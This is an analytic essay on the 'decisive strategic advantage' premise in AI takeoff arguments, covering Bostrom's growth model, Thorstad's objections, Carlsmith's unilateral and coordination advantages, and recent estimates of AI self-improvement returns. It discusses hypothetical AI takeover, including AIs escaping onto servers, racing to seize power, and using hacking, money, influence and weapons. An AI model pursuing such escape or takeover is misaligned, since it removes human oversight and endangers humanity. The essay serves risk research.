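# Decisive Strategic Advantage in AI Takeoff: How to Judge the Premise, Its Critics and the Accumulative Alternative

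## What the premise claims and where it stands in the argument

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the whole world, whether or not it does so. The term comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom uses it in an argument about human extinction. If an AI system became able to improve itself so quickly that no other machine, company or government could keep up, it might be able to take control of the world, and humanity's future would then depend on its goals. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a critic of this argument, calls it the best-known argument for existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of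 an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential.

A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom calls it fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years. Thorstad reports that Bostrom thinks the takeoff is highly likely to be either fast or moderate. Speed matters because a rival three months behind the leader has no chance of catching up if the takeoff lasts days, but may have a good chance if it lasts decades.

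A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom says this agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship, and a friendly machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves people alone could all qualify. Bostrom even counts a shared moral code, if it coordinates behaviour tightly enough. A singleton can therefore arise by gradual agreement, without anyone gaining a decisive advantage, and it need not be a catastrophe. It could end arms races, for instance. But if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it, and no outside power is left to intervene.

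### The argument in steps

Thorstad credits the full argument to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Following his reconstruction, it runs like this:

1. AI systems gain the ability to improve their own intelligence. Their intelligence then grows at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. This is the singularity hypothesis.
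2. Because growth is so quick, one project is far ahead of all the others when it reaches superintelligence.
3. That lead amounts to a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The superintelligence uses the advantage to form a singleton.
5. Its goals conflict with ours. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence need not share human values. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same intermediate things, such as resources and their own survival, so even a harmless-sounding goal can set a machine against people.
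6. Unless people have taken strong corrective measures beforehand, existential catastrophe follows.

Steps 1 to 4 are the premise about power. The argument's pessimism comes from its claims about the AI's goals, so someone can accept all four steps and still expect a wonderful future, as Yudkowsky once did. Thorstad quotes him declaring in 2001 that reaching the singularity as fast as possible was "the Interim Meaning of Life", because superintelligence promised to solve many of the world's greatest ills.

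The singleton step deserves more attention than it usually gets. *The polarity problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows why. Suppose any given superintelligence has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned (having goals compatible with ours). If one superintelligence dominates the world, humanity's chance of safety is also about one in ten. If there are many, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and the essay concludes that people then have better odds. The figure for a single dominant system is true almost by definition. The conclusion about many systems is much less certain, because nine tenths of them would still be hostile or indifferent, and whether a friendly minority could protect anybody depends on how they all bargain and fight.

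### From Good to Bostrom

The oldest part is the growth claim, which the statistician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge repeated this condition when he quoted the passage in his essay on the singularity. Yudkowsky opened *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with the same paragraph and recast it as a question about returns on investment,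 asking how fast intelligence grows when a mind keeps reinvesting it in becoming more intelligent.

Good wrote about the first ultraintelligent machine but did not discuss how far behind the second would be, or whether being first would let the machine rule anyone. Bostrom addressed these questions in stages. His 2005 note describes an agency that gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to stop everyone else from catching up. That agency is a state, an elite group or an individual, and its lead might come from AI or molecular nanotechnology. In his 2014 argument, the machine itself can be the dominant agency.

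### Who holds the advantage

Both usages are still current, and people switch between them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert statements about advanced AI into three doctrines, two of whose adherents expect somebody or something to end up with overwhelming power. Adherents of the dominance doctrine think that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage over all others. Adherents of the extinction doctrine think that people will lose control of the superintelligence, so no human actor wins. The two groups largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop, but disagree about whether the operators can keep control of what they have built.

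Even within the dominance camp, accounts differ on who would hold the advantage. Amadori and colleagues cite a pitch deck from the AI company Anthropic, which predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That claim is about firms and the quality of their models. Amadori and colleagues also cite Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who make a claim about states and war when they liken a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Both claims appear in support of the same doctrine, but the pitch deck's prediction about the market could be right without anyone coming close to dominating the world.

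A company may lead its competitors by a year and still have no army, and its data centres stand on the territory of a government that could seize them. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter about decisive advantage, reports that he expects large powers that see an intelligence explosion coming to want to monitor the projects or take them over. A state already has an army and territory. When a reader suggested that the atomic bomb might have let the United States dominate the world, Grace found this plausible for a country that was a large fraction of the world, but thought it would have been hard for any small group inside the project. An AI system would start without soldiers or land, and would have to take them or be given them by people. But it would not depend on the loyalty of a staff as a human conspiracy does.

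A larger holder also needs a smaller gain from the technology. In a guest section of Grace's post, the researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A country that already produced a quarter of the world's output would need only a threefold rise to match everybody else combined, if their output stayed the same. Christiano's scepticism about small teams is therefore a much weaker argument against a superpower gaining a decisive advantage.

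### When one model runs as thousands of copies

The phrase "a single system" is ambiguous. Developers run thousands of copies of the same trained model at once, for customers with different and often opposed purposes. Grace observes that all the copies of an AI together could be more capable than the rest of humanity and still lack a decisive advantage, because different parties control different copies and the AI is therefore not a strategic unit. She adds that new technologies usually turn out this way.

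In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith proposes a rough test that treats a set of AI instances as one agent if they work towards the same impartially specified outcome in the world and share a lineage. Copies of the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) pass if their goals are of this kind, and so do new agents that old agents have trained to have the same goals. Two AIs from different laboratories that happen to have similar goals fail, as do copies that each have goals about what happens to their own instance. Carlsmith compares the copies to human clones, since an altruist's clones would all work for the same cause, while a selfish person's clones would be rivals.

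On this test, nobody can count agents by counting data centres or developers. Ten thousand copies of an AI system may be one agent or ten thousand, depending on whether they share goals, and goals are the hardest thing for outsiders to check.

If the copies turn out to be separate agents, a group of them may still have enough power between them. Carlsmith distinguishes several cases:

- A unilateral advantage, where one AI agent could take over without the cooperation of any other. This is the case Bostrom's argument needs.
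- A coordination advantage, where a set of agents could take over together and are able to coordinate.
- A correlation advantage, where people would lose power if enough agents grabbed for it within the same period, even with no plan between them.

Carlsmith admits that the last case stretches the word "strategic". It also depends heavily on timing. If two unrelated AIs escape onto servers in different countries six months apart, people may have dealt with the first escape before the second happens, but they may not have if the gap is only a few days. Carlsmith thinks the world can avoid a unilateral advantage by keeping power spread out, and should try to. He is more pessimistic about coordination, because the most likely way to keep one superintelligent agent in check is to have others watch it, and together those agents might have the power that none has alone.

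Shared goals do not guarantee united action either. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Koichi Takahashi (2023) points to two limits on how fast a spread-out system can react as a unit. Signals between distant copies travel no faster than light. A known trade-off in distributed computing also means that when the connection between machines breaks, a network cannot guarantee both that every machine answers requests and that all of them hold the same information. But Takahashi grants that the difficulty often disappears if the system can wait, and it would hardly slow a plan that unfolds over weeks.

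### Having it, using it, keeping it

Because the definition is about ability, an unused advantage is hard to recognise. The American monopoly on atomic weapons after 1945 is a common example. The United States never tried to use it to dominate the world, and readers of Grace's post disagreed about whether it could have. One thought it could have, had it been willing to bomb Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and that a few ruined cities would not have crippled it.

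Bostrom thinks an artificial system would be more likely than people to use such an advantage. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* gives as one reason that people hesitate to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, while a machine may not. This is plausible for a machine whose goals always leave it wanting more, but it need not hold for every machine, since an AI could equally have goals that a modest share of the world would satisfy.

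Carlsmith draws the same boundary in terms of safety. Once an AI could take over if it tried, people are relying on how it makes choices and no longer on what it is unable to do. He also notes that this ability comes in degrees. Any attempt has some probability of success, so successive systems may have better and better odds without any of them acquiring a decisive advantage on a particular day.

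An AI may attempt a takeover even when its odds of success are poor. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, imagines two AIs that could each take over the world given enough preparation. The longer either one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each therefore has a reason to act early, even with a slim chance of success, if waiting would reduce that chance further. So an attempted takeover would not show that the attacker had a decisive advantage.

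An advantage may also have to last to count as decisive. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that domination may require safety from future as well as present attacks, which is a stricter requirement than the power to destroy. Takahashi's standard is stricter still, because the holder must have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. The American atomic monopoly, which ended with the first Soviet test in 1949, would probably fail that standard.

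A temporary lead can become lasting, though. Rivals normally catch up, but Takahashi describes how a leader who is ahead partly by luck might first gain something that rivals cannot undo. Bostrom suggests this might be surveillance and other security technology good enough to stop any challenger from arising, which could make a singleton permanently stable. Amadori and colleagues describe a version for states, in which the leader uses threats or military action to force every other AI programme to stop. They add that it is unclear whether the winning state would itself remain stable. A permanent dictatorship would need a lasting advantage, but a brief one is enough for extinction if its holder kills everyone during that time.

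### The questions to settle

The premise raises three questions. The first is whether machine intelligence would grow fast enough once it contributes to its own improvement, and Thorstad's objections focus on this question. The second is whether the front-runner would then be far enough ahead of the runner-up, given that rivals copy its work, hire its staff, spy on it and sometimes confiscate its technology. The third is whether a lead in AI could be turned into control over armies, territory and people who would resist. Slower growth gives rivals more time to close the gap, and a smaller gap makes resistance easier, so doubts about an earlier question also weaken the case on the later ones.

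A fourth, separate question is whether catastrophe could come without any decisive advantage. Sotala thinks it could. He defines a "major strategic advantage" as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe means serious damage on a global scale and ten million deaths or more. An AI that was very good at biological warfare, hacking or manipulation might have that advantage even if it were mediocre at everything else. Such a disaster would still be far from existential, however. Thorstad reports growing agreement that even the deliberate use of all existing nuclear weapons to kill everyone would likely fall far short of existential catastrophe. Sotala replies that a lesser disaster could disrupt institutions and make the next failure worse, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh bases a hypothesis on the accumulation of smaller harms. If either is right, even a complete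 refutation of the premise would not show that the world is safe.

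## Would machine intelligence grow fast enough? Bostrom's model and Thorstad's objections

Bostrom's argument for rapid growth rests on one equation from *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that people and machines put into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If recalcitrance doubles while optimization power stays the same, intelligence grows half as fast.

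Bostrom expects effort to rise and thinks recalcitrance will probably fall. Effort rises partly because a promising project attracts money and staff, but mainly because the AI itself supplies much of the effort after a point he calls the crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier post in Grace's reading-group series, summarises the rest of his reasoning. More intelligent machines are better at improving machines, so after the crossover each gain adds to the effort behind the next. Bostrom thinks this alone could produce a fast or moderate takeoff. Grace calls the argument one of the most controversial in the book and does not think it holds.

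### The equation in numbers

Let I stand for the system's intelligence, and let I = 1 be the level at which the system contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone outside it. Total effort is then proportional to 1 + I, where the 1 stands for the outsiders and the I for the system. Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance equals 1/I, so a system twice as intelligent needs only half as much effort to gain one more unit. He also supposes that outside effort alone would double the system's capacity every 18 months, which fixes the constant k at ln 2 / 18 per month. Together these assumptions give

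dI/dt = k · I · (1 + I)

and, if the clock starts at I = 1 and t counts months,

I(t) = 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18)).

Thorstad gives the milestones as a doubling in 7.5 months, a thousandfold gain in 17.9 and infinite intelligence at 18, when the denominator reaches zero. Most of the growth comes at the end. The system needs 15.5 months to become ten times as intelligent, about ten more weeks to become a hundred times as intelligent, and another week to become a thousand times as intelligent. Its intelligence becomes infinite within a day after that. This is hyperbolic growth, which has a vertical asymptote at a finite date, unlike exponential growth, which doubles at regular intervals and stays finite.

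Such a model is useful if it fits well over a long stretch before something stops the process, as something will before it reaches infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working in the field believes the infinity is real.

Bostrom's result depends almost entirely on his assumption about recalcitrance. The table below keeps his starting point and starting speed and changes only that assumption. Apart from the doubling and thousandfold figures in the first column of results, the numbers are this report's own calculations, not Bostrom's or Thorstad's.

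| Gain in intelligence | Recalcitrance falls as 1/I | Recalcitrance stays constant | Recalcitrance rises as √I |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 7.5 months | 10.5 months | 12.7 months |
| 3-fold | 10.5 months | 18 months | 2 years |
| 10-fold | 15.5 months | 3.7 years | 7.3 years |
| 1,000-fold | 18 months | 13.5 years | 129 years |
| 10,000-fold | 18 months | 18 years | 425 years |

A thousandfold gain takes anywhere from a year and a half to more than a century. Yet the first doubling takes about a year or less in all three cases, so they would be hard to tell apart at that stage with only a rough measure of intelligence. Ord points out more generally that whether growth runs to infinity depends on the whole course of the curve. Without strong assumptions about the curve's shape, measurements over a limited part of it can't confirm an explosion or rule one out.

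### What a delay does to the model

Bostrom's equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain immediately sped up research. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of the gains. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum above zero, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so intelligence can't become infinite in finite time, however large the gains are.

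Growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if the improvement loop gets shorter quickly enough. Ord's example comes from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher who imagined machines taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the machines then think twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, so that infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Ord finds it very unlikely that real generation times could shrink towards zero like this. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process takes decades, and designing better pretraining (the first and longest stage of training a model) takes months. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software around itself, but they affect only a small part of what makes a system better and would soon run out of improvements.

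A delay does not necessarily make growth slow, however. Suppose Bostrom's model stays the same except that gains feed back only once every six months. By this report's own calculation, the system is then about 4 times as intelligent as at the start after 18 months, when intelligence in the original model becomes infinite. It is about 220 times as intelligent after three years, and more than 11,000 times after three and a half. Intelligence no longer becomes infinite, and a thousandfold gain takes a little over twice as long as in the original model, but this is still a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

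Ord thinks growth could plausibly go through several phases. It would start at the exponential rate that human researchers can manage, speed up as AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, settle into a faster exponential once the generation time can fall no further, and then level off.

### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines could come close to human intelligence. His five objections concern what would happen next, and he starts with the burden of proof. The singularity hypothesis requires sustained accelerating growth. Some advocates imagine machines two or three orders of magnitude beyond the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for this. A thousandfold gain takes almost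 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years even with a doubling every two years.

Rapid growth also tends to end. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 projected that it would reach infinity by 2026. Thorstad cites United Nations projections that it will level off at around 11 billion. He concludes that a claim of sustained explosive growth has a low prior probability and needs a lot of evidence.

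A commenter on *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions that prior, citing David Roodman's work on economic history, which suggests that growth has been hyperbolic over the very long run. If so, an explosion would continue an old pattern. The commenter admits that a pattern in economic output does not imply a singularity in intelligence. The population forecast is also a reason for caution, since population growth slowed within about a decade of its publication.

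A burden-of-proof argument can show that a claim lacks support, which is weaker than showing that it is false. Thorstad's summary of his result has moved toward the weaker claim. The abstract of his 2022 working paper calls the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published abstract calls them "undersupported". But in the body of the published paper, he still thinks that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial.

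His next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked, where the easy catches come first. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty US drug approvals in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Agricultural research spending in developed countries rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

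The case nearest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept the law going by using far more labour and capital. Thorstad argues that handing the work to machines would not solve this, because easy discoveries would be scarce no matter who did the research.

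He is right about the shortage, but growth slows only if difficulty rises faster than the research workforce. Ord sets out this race with an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating some of each other's work when they work at the same time. With a fixed human workforce, any β above zero keeps growth below exponential.

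Now suppose AI does the research, and let A be the efficiency with which it uses computing power. As AI becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, and growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β. Progress can then accelerate even if each improvement is harder than the last. The commenter under *Summary* makes this objection to a post on Thorstad's blog, and adds that the paper itself avoids the mistake. Whether λ is larger than β is an empirical question that researchers have tried to settle by measurement since 2024.

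Bottlenecks are another obstacle, because they can slow a process even when most of it has become very fast. In an example Thorstad borrows from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, developers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, so the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Many parts of AI research are hard to speed up. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, and nobody can quickly make all of these thousands of times more efficient. Some basic algorithms may already be close to the best possible.

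This is a strong argument against gains of a thousandfold or more in a short time. It is much weaker against smaller accelerations, since Thorstad's own example allows a tenfold speed-up. In his conclusion, Ord considers AI research running at ten times its human-only pace, which would deliver a decade of progress every year. He thinks this would bring many of the dangers of an explosion even if the shape of the growth curve never changed.

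Thorstad's fourth reason is that physics sets limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom. Packing more of them together makes chips overheat, and a new plant costs billions of dollars. Most forecasters he cites expected Moore's law to end this decade or thought it already had. But the end of Moore's law would not limit how many chips a developer could buy or how efficiently its software could use them.

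Few people in this debate think growth could continue forever, so the important question is how far it could go. Ord lists several possible limits. The best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may also lack information that no amount of computing power can replace. An explosion could therefore stall well below the limits of intelligence. It could also stall far above the human level, and the history of transistors doesn't show which is more likely.

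### Does intelligence keep pace with computing power?

The last of Thorstad's five reasons is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of five fields: computer chess, computer Go, protein folding, weather prediction, and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. Thorstad also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which few people would accept.

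Whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programmers rate their programs in Elo points, and Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a measure of strength defined by the odds of winning. On the usual chess scale, 400 points correspond to tenfold odds. A program that gains 50 points a year is improving linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent rise by a third every year, which is exponential growth. Percentages can be misleading in a similar way. A system that goes from 99 to 99.9 per cent correct gains less than one percentage point but makes only a tenth as many mistakes.

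*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) uses the same fact to argue against a singularity, since exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. The argument applies to exponential growth but not to Bostrom's hyperbola, which goes to infinity at 18 months. Ord shows that taking a logarithm never removes an asymptote, so the logarithm of Bostrom's curve also goes to infinity at 18 months.

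Thorstad anticipates part of this. He writes that defenders can propose a better measure, provided that it shows consistent exponential gains and supports their argument. A thousandfold gain on some scale is alarming only if it also makes the system much better at designing AI or at achieving its goals in the world. That demand is fair, but critics who take comfort from linear gains need to justify their scale too, and an Elo rating or a weather-forecasting score is a poor guide to how well a machine can do research.

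### Turing and Moore's law

Chalmers tries to connect intelligence to design ability with what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that skill at designing intelligent machines always rises in step with intelligence. If that is true, each generation of machines can improve on the last by at least as large a proportion as the last improved on its own predecessor. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing, a pioneer of computing, with an average person. Chalmers suggests that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet it allowed Turing to produce a computer when the average person would have produced nothing of importance.

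Thorstad makes two objections. First, the example comes from a single moment at the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. It is also not obvious that the gap in design ability was small, since the computer itself is evidence that it was large.

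Both objections succeed against the example, but the first also limits Thorstad's own evidence. The productivity of semiconductor research from 1971 to 2014 covers a longer part of the curve than Turing's career does, but it is still only part of the curve, and people did most of the research in that period.

Bostrom offers more to examine than Chalmers does, including five reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. Thorstad finds three of them plausible but too weak:

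- Engineers might copy a human brain into software and then quickly simplify the copy so that it runs faster. Bostrom himself concedes that returns could soon diminish.
- An AI might absorb far more text, such as the whole Library of Congress. Humanity already has that knowledge, and it has taken people only so far.
- Developers might run the system on more and faster hardware. Fifty years of rapid hardware growth did not produce a comparable rise in intelligence.

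Bostrom's remaining two arguments are that a single software insight might produce superintelligence in one step, and that AI might take off once its general reasoning is good enough to improve itself. Thorstad thinks both restate the hypothesis, and he is right that Bostrom gives no evidence for either.

Bostrom uses history to support the crucial formula, recalcitrance equal to 1/I. He supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software, while the effort behind it stays constant. Each doubling then adds twice as much capacity as the last for the same effort, so recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. Thorstad replies that both assumptions are historically wrong. He argues that hardware capacity doubled but intelligence did not, and that sustaining the doublings took eighteen times as much research by the end of the period as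 at the start. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

The eighteenfold figure is not enough to support that conclusion, because it measures the effort behind each doubling, whereas Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort behind each added unit. If the unit is a transistor and the count doubles every two years, a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971, for eighteen times the effort. The effort per added transistor therefore fell enormously. On these figures, recalcitrance fell roughly as I^−0.8, where Bostrom has I^−1. With this correction, intelligence in his equation reaches infinity after about 23 months instead of 18.

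But if intelligence rises by one unit with each doubling of hardware, as the chess and weather figures suggest, then by the same arithmetic each unit takes about 14 per cent more effort than the last. These increases compound, while the system's own contribution rises only in proportion to its intelligence, so growth soon slows. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends much more on the weak link between computing power and intelligence than on the rising effort needed to sustain Moore's law.

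### More researchers instead of better ones

That link may matter less if AI research depends on the number of researchers as well as their intelligence. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a model, even if they do not make any copy twice as intelligent. The commenter under *Summary* thinks the best arguments for an explosion rely on this growth in numbers. If investment keeps lowering the price of a year of research, the amount of intellectual labour could grow hyperbolically. AI would then do orders of magnitude more thinking than people, though that would not prove that any machine is orders of magnitude more intelligent than a human.

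People disagree about how far copies of an AI model can replace colleagues. In *Rebooting the singularity*, the forum user cdkg presents a reply to recent critics of the singularity hypothesis, co-written with Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. A reader objected that identical copies bring no new ideas, and that AI models need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy. cdkg answered that copies would work on different tasks in parallel, so accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison. A firm that keeps hiring people must accept weaker candidates, but every copy of a talented engineer would be as good as the first. The reader replied that a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would share all her blind spots.

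The reader accepted that a couple of extra Avas would increase output roughly in proportion. The disagreement is about thousands of them. Diminishing returns are likely at that scale, but Jones's equation already allows for them, because λ falls as researchers duplicate one another's work. The objection therefore makes explosive growth less likely but doesn't rule it out.

cdkg and Davidson separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. They think the objections are much less compelling against the weak version, which they consider nearly as worrying for AI safety. The abstract of a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar line. It rates the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable, but a rapid change in capabilities large enough to matter for safety as credible.

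Thorstad dislikes this way of responding. In a podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he discusses why people keep retreating to weaker versions of their claims when challenged. He has a point if they still draw the original conclusions. Someone who gives up the claim of a thousandfold gain within months can no longer assume that the leading project will leave everyone else behind. But replacing a premise with a weaker one isn't evasive if the conclusion still follows, so we have to test whether the weaker premise still supports a decisive advantage.

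### What remains of the case for a decisive advantage

Thorstad attacks the reason that Bostrom and Yudkowsky give for expecting a decisive strategic advantage, but he does not argue that one is impossible. The example of a second project that follows the same path as the leader, one month behind, shows how important that reason is. In Bostrom's model, when the leader's intelligence reaches infinity, the follower is only about 25 times as intelligent as it was at the start. With constant recalcitrance, the follower starts about 7 per cent behind the leader, and the gap then shrinks towards 4 per cent (own arithmetic in both cases). A trivial lead therefore becomes unlimited under hyperbolic growth but not under ordinary exponential growth.

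Thorstad sees three challenges for anyone who argues, without relying on the singularity hypothesis, that AI threatens humanity's existence. One is to show how an AI could form a singleton. Bostrom acknowledges that if powerful systems emerge slowly, other projects have time to compete and people have time to learn and react.

Another hurdle is to show that the system would be capable enough. Without near-magical intelligence, an AI has to rely on more ordinary means. Thorstad's example is an earlier paper by Carlsmith, which lists hacking, money, social influence, coordination and access to weapons. Thorstad accepts that these could do great damage, but thinks nobody has shown in enough detail how they would destroy humanity or permanently end its prospects. Stronger arguments for fast growth would not remove this hurdle, because even a very intelligent system has to act in the physical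 world.

The third hurdle is urgency. If the danger is distant, safety work on today's systems may be useless for later ones, just as precautions designed for older, rule-based expert systems would do little for neural networks. Later generations will also know more and have more money. But machine intelligence could reach the human level soon and then improve slowly, which would make the work urgent even if Thorstad is right about growth. Ord lists minor examples of AI already helping to build AI, and reports that leading companies talk increasingly about having AI design its successors.

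The hurdles are real, but they do not show that a decisive advantage requires a singularity. The singularity hypothesis concerns how far machine intelligence rises above ours, while a decisive advantage depends on how far one holder is ahead of everyone else and whether the others can resist. A reader of *Summary* asked why growth must continue for long after the discontinuity, if the discontinuity comes when people stop being the most intelligent agents and lose control of their future. Thorstad replied that a brief acceleration gives something like population growth since 1800, which was impressive but not a break in history. The only alternative he could see was one or a few sudden leaps, and relying on those would abandon the original appeal to self-improvement. His answer defends the definition of the hypothesis he set out to refute, but it leaves open whether a modest multiple of human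 ability, in the right hands, would be enough to dominate the world.

The multiple required depends on who holds it. Christiano's estimates ranged from a threefold rise in productivity for a very large country to a 10,000-fold rise for a small team. Productivity differs from Bostrom's I, so these estimates can be compared only roughly with the table. In the table, a 10,000-fold gain takes 18 months, 18 years or 425 years, depending on recalcitrance, while a threefold gain takes between 10.5 months and two years in every case.

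Thorstad's objections therefore greatly weaken the idea that a small laboratory, or a single AI starting with few resources, could quickly outgrow the world. They do much less to weaken the idea that a superpower could do so by using AI to multiply its existing strengths. Even then, a threefold gain would be enough only if everyone else's output stood still, and two years would give rivals time to respond.

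## What models and measurements since 2024 say about self-improving AI

Whether AI research would speed itself up depends on the ratio of λ to β in Jones's equation. Economists often call this ratio r = λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Each doubling of software efficiency halves the computing power needed to train an equally good model.

If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last when r is above 1, and more time when r is below 1. The table shows an example of each, assuming that the first doubling takes a year and that twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast (own arithmetic).

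| Doubling of efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.7 months | 16.2 months |
| Third | 9.5 months | 21.7 months |
| Fourth | 8.5 months | 29.3 months |
| Tenth | 4.2 months | 14.5 years |
| All ten (a thousandfold gain) | 6.3 years | 53 years |

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. With r at 1.2, growth is hyperbolic and efficiency becomes infinite after a little over nine years. With r at 0.7, the tenth doubling of efficiency takes about as long as the first six together. λ affects how sharply progress speeds up or slows down. If researchers duplicate so much of each other's work that doubling their number makes discovery only 1.4 times as fast, the second doubling of efficiency takes 11.3 months with r at 1.2 and 13.9 months with r at 0.7.

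### Estimates of r

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works as long as efficiency grows at a steady rate. The paper assumes that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so r is exactly 1, the border between software progress speeding up and slowing down.

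The result is very uncertain. Other estimates they cite for the yearly gain in efficiency include 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest ones, for pretraining alone, and tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year in every case, these give an r of 0.4, 0.8 and 2.1 (own arithmetic). Separate estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models put a good deal of probability above 1, but the ranges are wide and also include values below 1.

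None of this contradicts Thorstad's claim that good ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil and colleagues (2024) and a 2025 Forethought report by Eth and Davidson as finding that software progress would not accelerate without further feedback, such as AI doing some of the research. But with r near 1, a growing AI workforce could roughly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so that difficulty is now a much weaker reason to rule out acceleration.

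The simple model describes research that AI does alone. For today's research, which people and AI do together, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable and by how much more capable AI becomes when software improves. If the product is above 1, progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

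They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. On Epoch's data, doubling software efficiency corresponds to a gain of about 4.5 points. With r at 1, a gain of that size has to double research effort, or increase it by roughly 15 per cent per point. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

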